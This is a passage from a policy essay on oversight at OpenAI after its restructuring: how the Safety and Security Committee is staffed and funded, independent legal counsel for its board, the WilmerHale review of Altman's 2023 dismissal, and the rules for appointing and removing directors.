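Management can also reorganise the teams from which a board would borrow staff. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving in July 2026 as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical scorecard, counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in roughly two years. A merger can have good reasons, such as making safety part of everyday research. But a board committee that relied on one of those teams could have lost its staff in a reorganisation that had nothing to do with the committee.

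Outside experts on contract suit short or very specialised work, such as testing what a model knows about dangerous viruses. A firm with several clients has less to fear from angering one of them than an employee has from angering an employer, but it still wants more work, so it matters whether the board or the company signs the contract. In May 2024 OpenAI promised to retain outside experts to support the SSC, which made the company their client. The evaluators who began working inside OpenAI in November 2026 also have their agreements with the company, although OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Contractors also take much of what they have learned with them when the job ends.

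The restructuring agreements contain a better version of the contract model. Paragraph 20 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the attorney general choose and hire experts to review certain major decisions, such as a change of control, and requires OpenAI's nonprofit to pay the reasonable costs. The memorandum does not give the SSC the same right when it reviews a model.

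A board probably needs a mix of its own employees, contractors, and borrowed engineers, with its own employees in charge. A small permanent staff could direct the contractors, know which engineer to borrow for a week, and notice when either had left something out.

### The Support and Services Agreement

Paragraph 13 of the memorandum gives the Foundation its claim on the business's employees, research and AI models through the Support and Services Agreement. The business must also supply intellectual property, software tools and help with day-to-day operations, all without charge. It cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent.

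These terms are unusually good for an overseer. Managers cannot refuse a reasonable request because of its cost, and they cannot wait for the contract to run out. The main express limit is that access to research and intellectual property must preserve their value, which analysts could presumably satisfy by signing a confidentiality agreement.

But the agreement only lets the Foundation use the company's staff and does not give it staff of its own. An engineer on loan is still an employee of OpenAI Group, often with shares in it, and will go back to a manager there. The memorandum does not specify who judges the engineer's work during the loan or whether the company may dismiss the engineer. Korbak's case suggests why this matters. He had investigated why the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor, a subject on which the SSC might want a briefing. The company dismissed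 him for policy violations that he disputes, and there is no public sign that it needed the committee's agreement.

The Foundation's full board, not the SSC, decides disputes over what the Foundation needs. If Kolter wanted ten engineers and management offered two, he would have to take the dispute to a board of eleven. Nine of its members, including Altman, are also directors of the business that would have to give up the engineers. That may make no difference when relations are good, but in a dispute like the one in 2023, Altman, as chief executive, would have a vote on his overseers' staffing unless he stepped aside.

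*OpenAI Report Card* goes further than the text when it claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the SSC properly. Paragraph 13 does not mention the committee. If the Foundation's board never asks for analysts, the business does not have to send any. The paragraph also does not mention cash, so it is unclear whether the Foundation could use the provision to get money for salaries. The agreement itself may be clearer, but OpenAI has not published it.

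Under another paragraph, the overseers rely on the company even for instruction in their duties. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training meant to ensure they serve the mission and not private interests. Outside lawyers and the business's chief compliance officer give the training.

Anthropic's trustees can also request resources from the company they oversee, so they could face the same problem. Either body would best use such a right to support analysts it had hired itself. The company would provide computer accounts, processing time and desks near the safety teams, and the overseer would pay and manage the analysts.

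### Who works for the Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has hired people, though apparently not to oversee the business. Its first full-time employees arrived in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads its AI resilience programme, and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced science grantmaker, leads its life sciences work. Others support grantmaking and general operations. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone was working full time on oversight or for the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The Foundation also had no chief executive.

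Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) raised the question of the committee's capacity within weeks of the deal. Fortune (2025) quoted another critic of the company as "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's committee could hire staff.

Not much seems to have changed since September. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and can judge technical evidence for himself, which is a real gain for the committee. But the announcement of his appointment did not mention anyone to help him. The OpenAI Foundation was evidently recruiting in August, when it published an invitation to "come build" the organisation. Its later news items cover grants and programmes and do not mention a chief executive or an oversight team. A foundation does not announce every analyst it hires, so one or two people may be working for the SSC without an announcement.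 Still, OpenAI had a strong reason to mention them after the Hugging Face incident, when a senator and several campaign groups were asking what the committee had done.

OpenAI's first annual report on its mission could settle the matter. Paragraph 17 of the memorandum requires the business to publish such a report at least once a year. OpenAI had not published one by September, and none seems to have appeared since, although the first anniversary of the restructuring passed on 28 October. The report may include little about staffing, because a PBC's board has considerable freedom over what its benefit report covers, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. Not For Private Gain has asked for specific figures on the SSC's money, staff and access to technology, so that outsiders can compare one year with the next. OpenAI could also let the committee write part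 of the report, much as Anthropic (2026) ended its public benefit report with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, may have explained the lack of oversight staff when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He said the business "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". It is sensible for the company to do the research, but Taylor also gave it the job of ensuring safety, and he did not mention the Foundation's job of checking whether the company does so.

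OpenAI had described the nonprofit in much the same way before the restructuring. In April 2025 it convened a commission to gather views on "how OpenAI's philanthropy can address long-term systemic issues", and the commission consulted more than 500 people and 100 organisations over three months (OpenAI Nonprofit Commission, *Nonprofit Commission Report*, 2025). That May, OpenAI told California's attorney general that the nonprofit's shares would give it the resources for programmes that spread the benefits of AI. Directors who see the Foundation mainly as a grantmaker will naturally hire grantmaking staff first.

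### What a delay would cost the Foundation

When the restructuring took effect, the Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain valued the stake at close to $200 billion.

Nearly all of that wealth, however, is in shares of the company the Foundation oversees. Shares in a private company are hard to sell in large amounts without the company's cooperation, and the Foundation's shares would lose value whenever it did something investors disliked.

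If the SSC held back an important model for several months and the share price fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose $13 billion on paper at the October 2025 valuation of $130 billion. At the September 2026 valuation, it would lose about $20 billion.

Suppose the Foundation sets up an oversight office of 30 people at $1 million each, including office space, travel and computing, for a total of $30 million a year. That would be generous for most analysts, though perhaps not for the researchers whom AI companies are also trying to hire. A sum equal to the paper loss from a single delay would fund the office for about 433 years at the lower valuation and 667 years at the higher one.

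The Foundation can easily afford analysts, so a lack of money cannot explain a shortage of staff. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, and the hypothetical office would cost 3% of that.

The larger figure is more worrying, because it gives the Foundation a financial reason not to act on what its analysts find. A director could sincerely believe that losing $13 billion, which would pay for a great deal of medical research, would do more harm than releasing the model. Paragraph 8 of the memorandum bars the directors of the business from considering shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. But a director could describe the lost grants as a loss to the mission, which is the one thing directors must consider.

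The calculation overstates the conflict in some respects. If the delay is short and the model sells well afterwards, the share price may recover, and a charity that plans to hold its shares for years would lose little. The Foundation's planned spending is only about half a percent of the value of its stake, so even a lasting 10% fall need not force it to cut grants for a long time. A disaster after a hasty release could also lower the share price much more than a delay would.

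The warrant makes the conflict somewhat worse. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would take it to roughly $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares. The warrant pays nothing for smaller growth, so its holder gains from a strategy with some chance of enormous growth, even at a higher risk of failure. This is an odd incentive for an organisation whose duties include slowing the company down, though it probably has little influence on any one decision because no director receives the extra shares personally.

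Decisions about the company can affect the Foundation's wealth in other ways. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether its contribution would come from new shares or from existing ones, possibly including the Foundation's. The group also questioned the Foundation's part in RAISE US, an organisation that will help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing through their businesses, whereas OpenAI's contribution came from the Foundation. The programme may be worthwhile, but a foundation with an independent budget should not pay for things the company would otherwise have bought itself.

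### Money that management cannot cut

A board's budget is independent if the board can spend it without asking managers and the amount does not fall when the board annoys them. Two precedents outside AI are useful.

An irrevocable trust funds Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outsiders that reviews the company's decisions about which posts to allow on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook, which later renamed itself Meta, committed $130 million to the trust in 2019 and cannot take the money back. The trust owns a separate company that employs the panel's staff, so Meta's managers cannot immediately stop staff salaries if a ruling embarrasses Meta.

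However, Meta can decide not to give the Oversight Board any more money. Facebook expected the first $130 million to last about six years. Meta added $150 million in July 2022, less than three years after the first commitment. In April 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that the board was planning layoffs. An irrevocable gift protects an overseer only until the money begins to run out. The overseer then depends on the company it has been criticising for more.

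A permanent endowment would avoid this. A fund that spends 4% of its value each year needs $750 million to support a $30 million office indefinitely. At the September 2026 valuation, the Foundation could raise that by selling less than 0.4% of its stake. It could put the proceeds into ordinary investments, under trustees who may spend them only on oversight. OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, which should make the sale much easier. But an office with permanent money can keep doing poor work. Somebody would need the power to replace its leaders, and whoever held that power would have some influence over what the office found.

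US law protects the budgets of audit committees, the board committees that supervise a company's accounts, without requiring an endowment. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after large accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301 requires a listed company to provide "appropriate funding, as determined by the audit committee", to pay the outside auditor and any advisers the committee hires, including lawyers. Federal rules also require the company to cover the committee's ordinary administrative expenses. The company pays every year and can lose its stock exchange listing if it does not comply.

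The law would not protect the SSC's budget even if OpenAI Group listed its shares, because the SSC is a committee of the Foundation and does not supervise the accounts. But OpenAI could copy the rule in a contract. An amendment to the Support and Services Agreement could let the SSC decide what it needs for oversight and require the business to provide cash as well as lend staff. Drafting the amendment would take a few lines, but enforcing it would be harder, because no stock exchange would require compliance and the two parties to the contract have almost the same directors. The attorneys general could help by writing the requirement into the restructuring agreements, because California's attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to court.

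A committee with a guaranteed budget may still have no staff of its own. Audit committees generally spend their money on the outside auditor and occasional advisers, and leave everyday checking to the company's internal auditors. The SSC has no equivalent of the outside auditor, so it would have to use the money to build a team.

A company-paid budget would be quicker to arrange, but an endowment would be safer in an open fight, because managers might stop paying the budget and leave the directors to sue. In November 2023, an office of 30 could have investigated Altman in Sutskever's place and spent that weekend talking to employees, but it could not have replaced the 747 people who signed the letter. The board could not have paid them to stay either, since Microsoft expected absorbing OpenAI's staff to cost about $25 billion, and a $750 million endowment is 3% of that. The Foundation's present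 stake is worth several times Microsoft's estimate, but in a similar crisis the shares would lose value just as the directors needed to sell them.

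## Lawyers who answer to the board

Even a board with good analysts needs legal advice. Directors who want to dismiss a chief executive need to know whether their duties allow it and what they can safely tell the staff the next day. Most boards take legal questions to the company's general counsel, who runs its legal department. That works badly when the board is considering removing the chief executive, because the general counsel reports to the chief executive.

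### Whom the general counsel represents

A company's lawyer represents the company. The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* (2023), a model that states adapt into binding rules, covers any lawyer for an organization, including a nonprofit. Wertlieb (2017), in *Organization as client (Rule 1.13)*, explained that California's rule also defines the client as the organization itself and "not its directors, officers, employees or other constituents".

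But an organization can act only through people, as the official comment in the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* points out. The general counsel normally takes instructions from the chief executive, who usually also has a large say in the general counsel's pay. If the directors and the chief executive fall out, both will claim to speak for the company. The board has the higher legal authority, and a lawyer who knows that an officer is seriously breaking a legal duty to the company is supposed to take the matter up to the board if necessary. But a chief executive who gave directors a misleading account of a safety review may not have clearly broken any such duty. The general counsel may also feel obliged to tell the chief executive what the directors have asked, and their discussions would then no longer be secret.

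In-house lawyers may also be witnesses to the events a board is investigating. In one part of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought about sending the model GPT-4 Turbo to a safety panel. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever admitted that he had not asked Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone to the panel. Kwon could hardly have run an inquiry into this accusation, but a lawyer hired by the directors could have interviewed him.

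Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, relays Toner's account that after the dismissal, an OpenAI lawyer told her the decision might bring the company down, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties unless she resigned immediately. Toner called this an intimidation tactic, though the lawyer may have sincerely believed the advice. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024) expressed "doubts" that the directors could lawfully put the interests of "all of humanity" first, to the exclusion of investors and employees.

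Those doubts seem overstated for a nonprofit's directors, especially since every investor and employee had signed an agreement that the mission came first. But letting the company collapse is a harder case than dismissing its chief executive, and no court has ruled on it. A director who hears such a warning during a crisis needs a second opinion within hours, from a lawyer who does not work for the company.

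### The power to hire separate counsel

Separate counsel would ideally start work well before a vote. The lawyers would explain whose interests the directors must serve, collect documents, interview witnesses one at a time, and put the allegations to the person accused. They would also check each sentence of a public statement against the evidence, because an executive can sue for defamation if the board wrongly calls them a liar.

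Another advantage of law firms over other investigators is that attorney-client privilege can cover much of what their inquiries find. This privilege lets a client keep confidential legal advice from courts and opponents. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that this is why boards favour investigations by law firms (*OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*, 2023).

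Rule 10A-3 under the US Securities Exchange Act, reproduced in eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, gives a listed company's audit committee the authority to hire "independent counsel and other advisers, as it determines necessary". The company must pay these advisers, as it does the outside auditor. The committee can therefore hire lawyers to investigate the chief executive without needing the chief executive to approve their fees.

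The rule does not bind private companies or nonprofits, but the OpenAI Foundation could adopt it for itself, probably with just a board resolution. If OpenAI Group or Anthropic lists its shares, the rule will cover that company's audit committee, but not the SSC or Anthropic's trustees.

### When directors can keep advice from one another

Legal privilege lets a board keep its lawyers' advice from outsiders, but a chief executive who sits on the board is not an outsider. Altman was a director of OpenAI in 2023 and is one again. In *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, Laster (2013), writing for Delaware's Court of Chancery, explained when directors can withhold legal advice from a fellow director.

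Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of its largest shareholder, which planned to nominate a new slate of directors. The other directors prepared a deal that would transfer a Miami Beach hotel and a subsidiary to companies controlled by one of them. When Kalisman asked, he was told that nothing was planned. On a Friday, he got notice of a board meeting the next day, with more than 370 pages of documents attached. The others approved the deal over his objection. He sued and asked for the advice the company's lawyers had given.

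Laster ruled that the company could not use privilege to keep from Kalisman what the other directors had seen. All directors are responsible for managing the company, so the law treats them as joint clients of its lawyers. The ruling followed earlier Delaware decisions, in particular *Moore Business Forms v. Cordant Holdings* (1996), and recognised three exceptions:

- The director may have agreed beforehand to receive less information.
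- The board may appoint a special committee without the director, provided that it does so openly and with the director's knowledge. The committee can hire its own lawyers and keep their advice private, at least for as long as its work requires.
- The board or a committee may withhold advice once the conflict is so plain that the director can no longer reasonably expect to be a client of the board's lawyers.

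Kalisman kept his access until 30 March, when the other directors openly formed a subcommittee that excluded him. Laster refused to set an earlier cutoff because they had misled Kalisman until then.

Directors who want to dismiss a chief executive by surprise can't announce a committee first. But if they work in secret, a court may later let the chief executive read the legal advice they received in the meantime. A court order would come too late to stop the dismissal, but lawyers who expect one will put less in writing, and the directors will have a thinner record when they need to explain themselves.

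A standing committee of outside directors that had hired a law firm before any conflict arose would mostly avoid this problem. The chief executive would already know about the committee and its lawyers, so a call between them would reveal nothing. Laster left open how much such a committee must tell the rest of the board. National Law Review describes a later Delaware ruling in which a director with ties to a controlling shareholder won access to most of the privileged material, but not to a special committee's communications with its own counsel.

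Managers have a much weaker claim to secrecy than a committee does. In *In re WeWork Litigation* (Bouchard 2020), two directors of the office-rental company WeWork had sued SoftBank, its main investor, on the company's behalf. The chief executive, whom SoftBank had chosen, then backed the creation of a new committee, which decided that the two had no authority to sue. The two directors asked for management's communications with its lawyers about the committee's creation, and management refused. Bouchard ordered the company to hand them over and to make the chief executive, the chief legal officer and an outside lawyer available for questioning. He held that managers cannot, on their own, keep the company's privileged information from its directors.

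These decisions apply to private Delaware corporations as well as listed ones, so they cover OpenAI Group and Anthropic. A court would probably apply similar principles to the Foundation, which is also a Delaware corporation, although none of these disputes involved a charity. Kolter and Anthropic's trustees get less help from the decisions because they are not directors of the businesses. They might rely on another passage in *Kalisman*, under which a shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as a director whom everyone understands to be acting as its representative. The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and the trust elects most of Anthropic's. But those directors owe duties to the whole company, and a court might not regard them as anyone's representatives.

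### Legal advice in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had lawyers before they acted. Toner later said that they told no one except their legal team that they would try to dismiss Altman, because they expected him to undermine them if he found out (Gizmodo). The legal advice they got does not appear to be public, and neither does the reason their announcement was so short. The lawyers may not be to blame for how little the directors said, since the directors may have ignored good advice or asked only whether the dismissal was legal.

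During the silence, Altman and the board were bargaining in private over what to say publicly and when, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023). At one point in the talks about his return, Altman offered to apologize publicly. Staff deciding whether to sign the letter saw none of this. Even in December, after she had left the board, Toner declined to describe the specific events behind the dismissal.

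*OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a commentary on her later interview, accepts that the board needed secrecy but criticizes its lack of preparation. It argues that the board had talked for weeks without a leak, so it had time to draft clear statements with its lawyers. The board could also have asked the executives who had complained to go on the record. The criticism about drafting is strong, since the lawyers already knew the secret. Asking executives for signed statements would have been much riskier, because any of them might have told Altman.

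### The WilmerHale review

The fullest inquiry into the dismissal came after the board had reversed it. On 8 December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board, made up of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale after interviewing several firms. The review took about three months. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board and its advisers.

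WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman had led to the dismissal, and that the board's short statement of 17 November had described its reasons accurately. The directors had not acted out of concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work, its finances, or what it had told investors and customers. WilmerHale also found that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman Rejoins OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) reported that Taylor told reporters on a call that the old board had acted in good faith.

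WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI announced this finding along with the new board's full confidence in Altman, who rejoined the board the same day. But the old directors did not need to show that removal was mandatory, since a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, an essay fairly sympathetic to Altman, interprets the phrase as a legal judgement that does not settle whether he lied to directors.

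The review was independent of management, and Altman was not on the board during it. It was less clearly independent of the deal that had brought him back. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under that deal, and the committee later recommended that the board endorse it. A finding that Altman had to go would have reopened the crisis they had come in to end. Taylor and Summers replied to such doubts by saying that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg Law early in the review that it "feels more like a showpiece" to restore confidence.

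Toner and McCauley complained in *The Economist* that OpenAI had given few specifics and had not released the investigation report to employees, the press or the public. OpenAI's summary mentions several briefings but no written report, so a complete report may not exist. Companies usually keep such findings private, partly to preserve legal privilege. The essay on Toner's interview calls her complaint ironic, because critics had faulted her own board for explaining too little.

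Toner has said that Altman repeatedly gave directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, whereas the summary rules out product safety as a cause of the dismissal. Both could be true if the directors objected to the inaccuracy and not to the products, but outsiders cannot check this because the summary describes no incidents. The special committee could have published a dated list of the main allegations, with a finding on each, without disclosing privileged material. It could also have asked WilmerHale to confirm publicly that the summary left out nothing that would change a reader's view, much as METR has done for redacted risk reports.

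### Who advises the Foundation now

It is not publicly known whether the OpenAI Foundation has its own lawyers. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose this in its first report on the mission, along with any times when directors' loyalties to the two boards had conflicted. The memorandum with the California Attorney General gives some reason for concern. It is meant to preserve the nonprofit's control over the business, but a deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed it for the nonprofit. The signature does not show who advised the nonprofit, which may well have had separate lawyers in the negotiations.

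The Foundation has plenty of work for a lawyer. Under paragraph 7, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval for any sale of material assets. Someone has to decide whether a large licensing deal counts as such a sale, and the business would usually prefer that it did not. The SSC's approval right also rests on a contract between the Foundation and the business, and OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. If the business's lawyers interpret these documents for both sides, the Foundation may never learn that it had a right to object.

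The annual training that paragraph 21 requires for directors who sit on both boards raises a similar problem. It covers what they owe to each board, which is a difficult subject. They serve the mission at Foundation meetings, but at OpenAI Group meetings they must also weigh shareholders' financial interests, except on safety and security, where paragraph 8 allows them to consider only the mission. When the Foundation asks the business for free staff, the same nine people can properly weigh the cost to shareholders at the Group's meeting but not at the Foundation's.

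The business's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers share the teaching, and the memorandum does not specify who chooses the lawyers. The choice matters because competent lawyers disagree about how much directors should worry about investors. A lawyer who shared Foley & Lardner's doubts would teach directors to worry more about them than Toner did. The compliance officer can usefully explain company policies, but the Foundation should choose the lawyer who explains what to do when its interests conflict with the business's.

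Anthropic's trustees may be able to get legal help through their contractual right to request resources from the company. Anthropic's outside lawyers helped set up the trust, so the trustees would need a different firm in a dispute over what its terms mean.

### Caution and silence

The most serious objection to giving boards more lawyers is that the lawyers may make boards worse at winning support. A lawyer is likely to be blamed if a careless sentence leads to a lawsuit, but is seldom blamed if the client's staff quit over a bland one. In December 2023, for example, two university presidents whom WilmerHale had coached gave Congress narrow, legalistic answers about antisemitism on campus, and one resigned within days. Three days after the testimony, OpenAI announced that it had hired the firm.

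OpenAI's statement of 17 November had much the same weakness. It was accurate, according to WilmerHale, but it persuaded almost nobody. Employees who read that Altman had not been "consistently candid" could not tell whether he had concealed a crime or made a trivial omission. More detail would have brought some legal risk, but the directors were about to lose the company's staff, a much greater danger than a defamation suit.

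Directors could ask their lawyers for the fullest account that the evidence supports, with a list of the risks in each paragraph, and then decide for themselves which risks to take. If they instead ask whether it is safer to say less, the lawyers will nearly always say yes. Directors would also need someone who understands how employees will read the account, since few lawyers are good at that.

Legal inquiries also take time. WilmerHale's took three months with the company cooperating, and no board could keep an inquiry of that size secret from its chief executive. A small inquiry beforehand, limited to documents and one or two trusted witnesses, might have taken a few weeks and caught the claims that Sutskever had not checked. A full inquiry would have to wait until the board had told Altman, so the board would need to include it in its plans for a dismissal.

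Independent counsel would probably not have kept Altman out, since 747 employees were ready to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them, but it might have changed the terms of his return. The directors secured a promise of an independent review, but apparently no promise that anyone outside the new board would see its findings. A lawyer negotiating for them that Tuesday could have asked for a written report, a publication date, and a chance for the departing directors to comment on the summary. Altman and Microsoft might have refused, but none of these requests would have blocked Altman's return, and the directors had more influence before they resigned than afterwards.

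## How directors are chosen, how long they serve and who can remove them

The directors who dismissed Altman sat on the board of a nonprofit that chose its own members, so their seats were about as safe from shareholders as the law can make them. Three of the four still gave up their seats within five days. Companies have long used rules on appointment, terms and removal to stop outsiders from replacing a board, but these rules can't make a director stay. They also determine who joins the board, and at OpenAI and Anthropic that may now be their more important function.

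### Staggered boards

At many companies every director stands for election each year, so an investor who controls most of the votes can replace the whole board at one annual meeting. A staggered board slows this down. Suppose a company has nine directors who serve three-year terms, with three terms ending in May 2027, three in May 2028 and three in May 2029. An investor who wins the vote in 2027 gets three seats and has to win again in 2028 to get a majority. An investor who arrives just after the 2027 meeting has to wait nearly two years for a majority.

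The terms would give directors little protection if shareholders could dismiss them between elections. By default, Delaware law lets shareholders with a majority of the votes remove a director for any reason. But if the board is staggered, they need cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter also has to stop shareholders from adding seats and filling them with allies. *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) calls a board with these protections an "effective" staggered board.

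"The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards" examined hostile bids for American companies from 1996 to 2000, that is, offers the target's directors opposed. Directors could usually block such a bid with a poison pill, a device that makes it ruinously expensive to buy a large stake without the board's consent. The bidder then had to replace the board. No bidder replaced an effective staggered board by election. Such a board raised an average target's chance of staying independent from 34% to 61%. It cut the first bidder's chance of success from 34% to 14%, and the chance of a sale to another buyer from 32% to 25%.

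Bebchuk and his colleagues estimated that this lowered the returns of the targets' shareholders by 8% to 10%, but for a mission-guarding board, staying independent is much of the point. Even so, on their figures, 39% of targets with an effective staggered board ended up with a new owner. No bidder had won an election against those boards, so the directors presumably agreed to sell even though their seats were safe, in many cases no doubt because the price was good.

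The evidence is less clear on whether staggered boards also harm companies that face no bid. *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (Bebchuk and Cohen, 2005) found that companies with staggered boards had lower market values. That comparison can't easily show whether the boards lowered the values, since weak companies may be the ones that want the protection. *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2017) followed companies over several decades as they adopted or dropped staggered boards, and found no evidence that adopting one lowered a company's value. After adoption, value tended to rise at companies that did a lot of research or relied on close ties with employees and partners. The paper's explanation is that a staggered board helps such a company promise that a long project will outlast a change of shareholders. *Settling the Staggered Board Debate*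 (Amihud, Schmid and Solomon, 2018) found no significant effect on value in either direction, on average.

AI companies look more like the research-heavy group, so a staggered board probably wouldn't deter many investors. This is a modest point in favour of staggered boards, but these studies mainly covered ordinary companies whose directors had no separate duty to a mission.

### Resignations and colleagues

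Staggered terms protect directors from shareholders, so they would not have prevented the resignations of November 2023. Delaware law lets a director resign at any time by giving notice, so no charter can stop a director from leaving.

A charter can control how vacant board seats are filled. OpenAI's directors had to bargain over names with Altman, while Microsoft passed him its objections. A standing rule could have required the directors to choose from a list they had agreed on months earlier, or let an outside institution nominate one of the new directors. Staff might still have refused to work under people they disliked, but Microsoft would have found it harder to object to a name already on the list than to one proposed by text message during the negotiations.

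An individual director at a nonprofit has more to fear from colleagues than from shareholders. Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had tried to push her off the board in autumn 2023 by misleading other directors, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Altman has said that he disagrees with her recollection. A fixed term, with removal only for serious misconduct, would have protected her seat. It would also have protected Altman's, which the four directors took away when they dismissed him as chief executive. WilmerHale later found that his conduct did not require his removal even from that job.

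### The Foundation's power to appoint and remove

Investors have very little say over who sits on OpenAI Group's board. Paragraph 2 of the California Attorney General's memorandum gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint the directors as long as it holds a special class of shares, Class N. This power doesn't depend on how much of the company the Foundation owns, so selling ordinary shares cannot weaken it. Under paragraph 7, OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, any other shares that vote on directors.

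The Foundation can also remove directors. Under OpenAI Group's charter, as described in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), so can holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation, but they can remove no more than a third of the full board in any 12 months. On a board of nine, the limit is three directors.

When the restructuring took effect, the Foundation held 26% of the business, Microsoft about 27%, and other investors and employees 47%. Two-thirds of the 74% outside the Foundation is about 49% of all the shares. If each share carries one vote, the other investors and employees, with 47%, fell just short, so nobody could use this power without Microsoft. Microsoft, in turn, needed the holders of slightly under half of that 47% to join it. Microsoft would lose this veto if OpenAI sold enough new shares to others to dilute the Foundation to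 20%. Microsoft would then hold about 21%, and the rest could reach two-thirds without it.

The charter leaves out the Foundation's own shares when it counts to two-thirds, which makes it much easier for other shareholders to pass a removal the Foundation opposes. If the rule required two-thirds of all the shares and the Foundation voted against, 66.7 of the other 74 percentage points, or about 90% of them, would have to be in favour. If the Foundation's stake were diluted to 20%, the figure would be 66.7 out of 80, or about 83%.

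| Votes needed to remove a director | Share of other holders who must agree if the Foundation has 26% | If it has 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of shares outside the Foundation (the charter, according to Fried and Reiter) | 67% | 67% |
| Two-thirds of all shares, with the Foundation opposed | 90% | 83% |

So the Foundation's stake doesn't protect its appointees from a removal vote, but they need little protection because the Foundation fills every vacancy. If shareholders removed three directors a year for three years, the Foundation would choose all nine replacements. Fried and Reiter conclude that the removal power has "little bite", which seems right, although a public vote against a director could embarrass the Foundation and make the successor more cautious.

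The Foundation could also give its control away. The memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board, which must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to weaken the Class N rights. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he could imagine OpenAI asking the attorneys general to change the agreement if its structure hurt the company's share price in a stock market listing. Such appointment rights can last a long time when the holder wants what investors want. The Hershey Trust, a charity with roughly 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey, chooses all of the company's directors and needs its profits to pay for a school. The Foundation's mission, by contrast, may require OpenAI to give up profits.

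### Two boards with nearly the same members

When the Foundation decides whether to replace a director of the business, that director is usually also one of the Foundation's eleven directors. Only Kolter and Christiano have no seat on the business's board, and they would need four of the other nine to vote with them for a majority.

OpenAI's *Our structure* justified the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit. Directors who sit on both boards know the business well and can inspect its records, and the Foundation could dismiss the chief executive without first having to defeat a separate board that wanted to keep him.

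Fried and Reiter see the overlap as a sign that the Foundation's directors are still too powerful, because the same few people exercise every formal power over the business and answer to no investor. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the overlap makes them too weak as overseers. Both could be right, because the directors have all the formal control they had in 2023 but less reason to use it against a company they also run.

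Altman took part in the negotiations that brought Taylor and Summers onto OpenAI's board, and the later directors joined a board that had publicly declared its full confidence in him. But Gioino's article overstates his role when it says he chose the current board himself. The old directors helped choose Taylor and Summers, and D'Angelo was one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman.

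In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both boards. Not For Private Gain pointed out that both banks are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. A director whose company relies on OpenAI's models may not want to delay the next one, though a bank also has a lot to lose from an unsafe model. Paragraph 15 of the memorandum requires a majority of the business's directors to be independent, with no relationship that could compromise their judgement, but lets the business's board decide who qualifies. OpenAI could publish the standard it applies and the result for each director.

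### The second nonprofit-only director

Both attorneys general wanted the Foundation's board to include someone besides Kolter who had no seat on the business's board, and they gave OpenAI a year, until late October 2026. In early September, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not yet named anyone. Christiano joined the Foundation's board later that month, but whether his appointment meets the condition depends on which state's wording applies.

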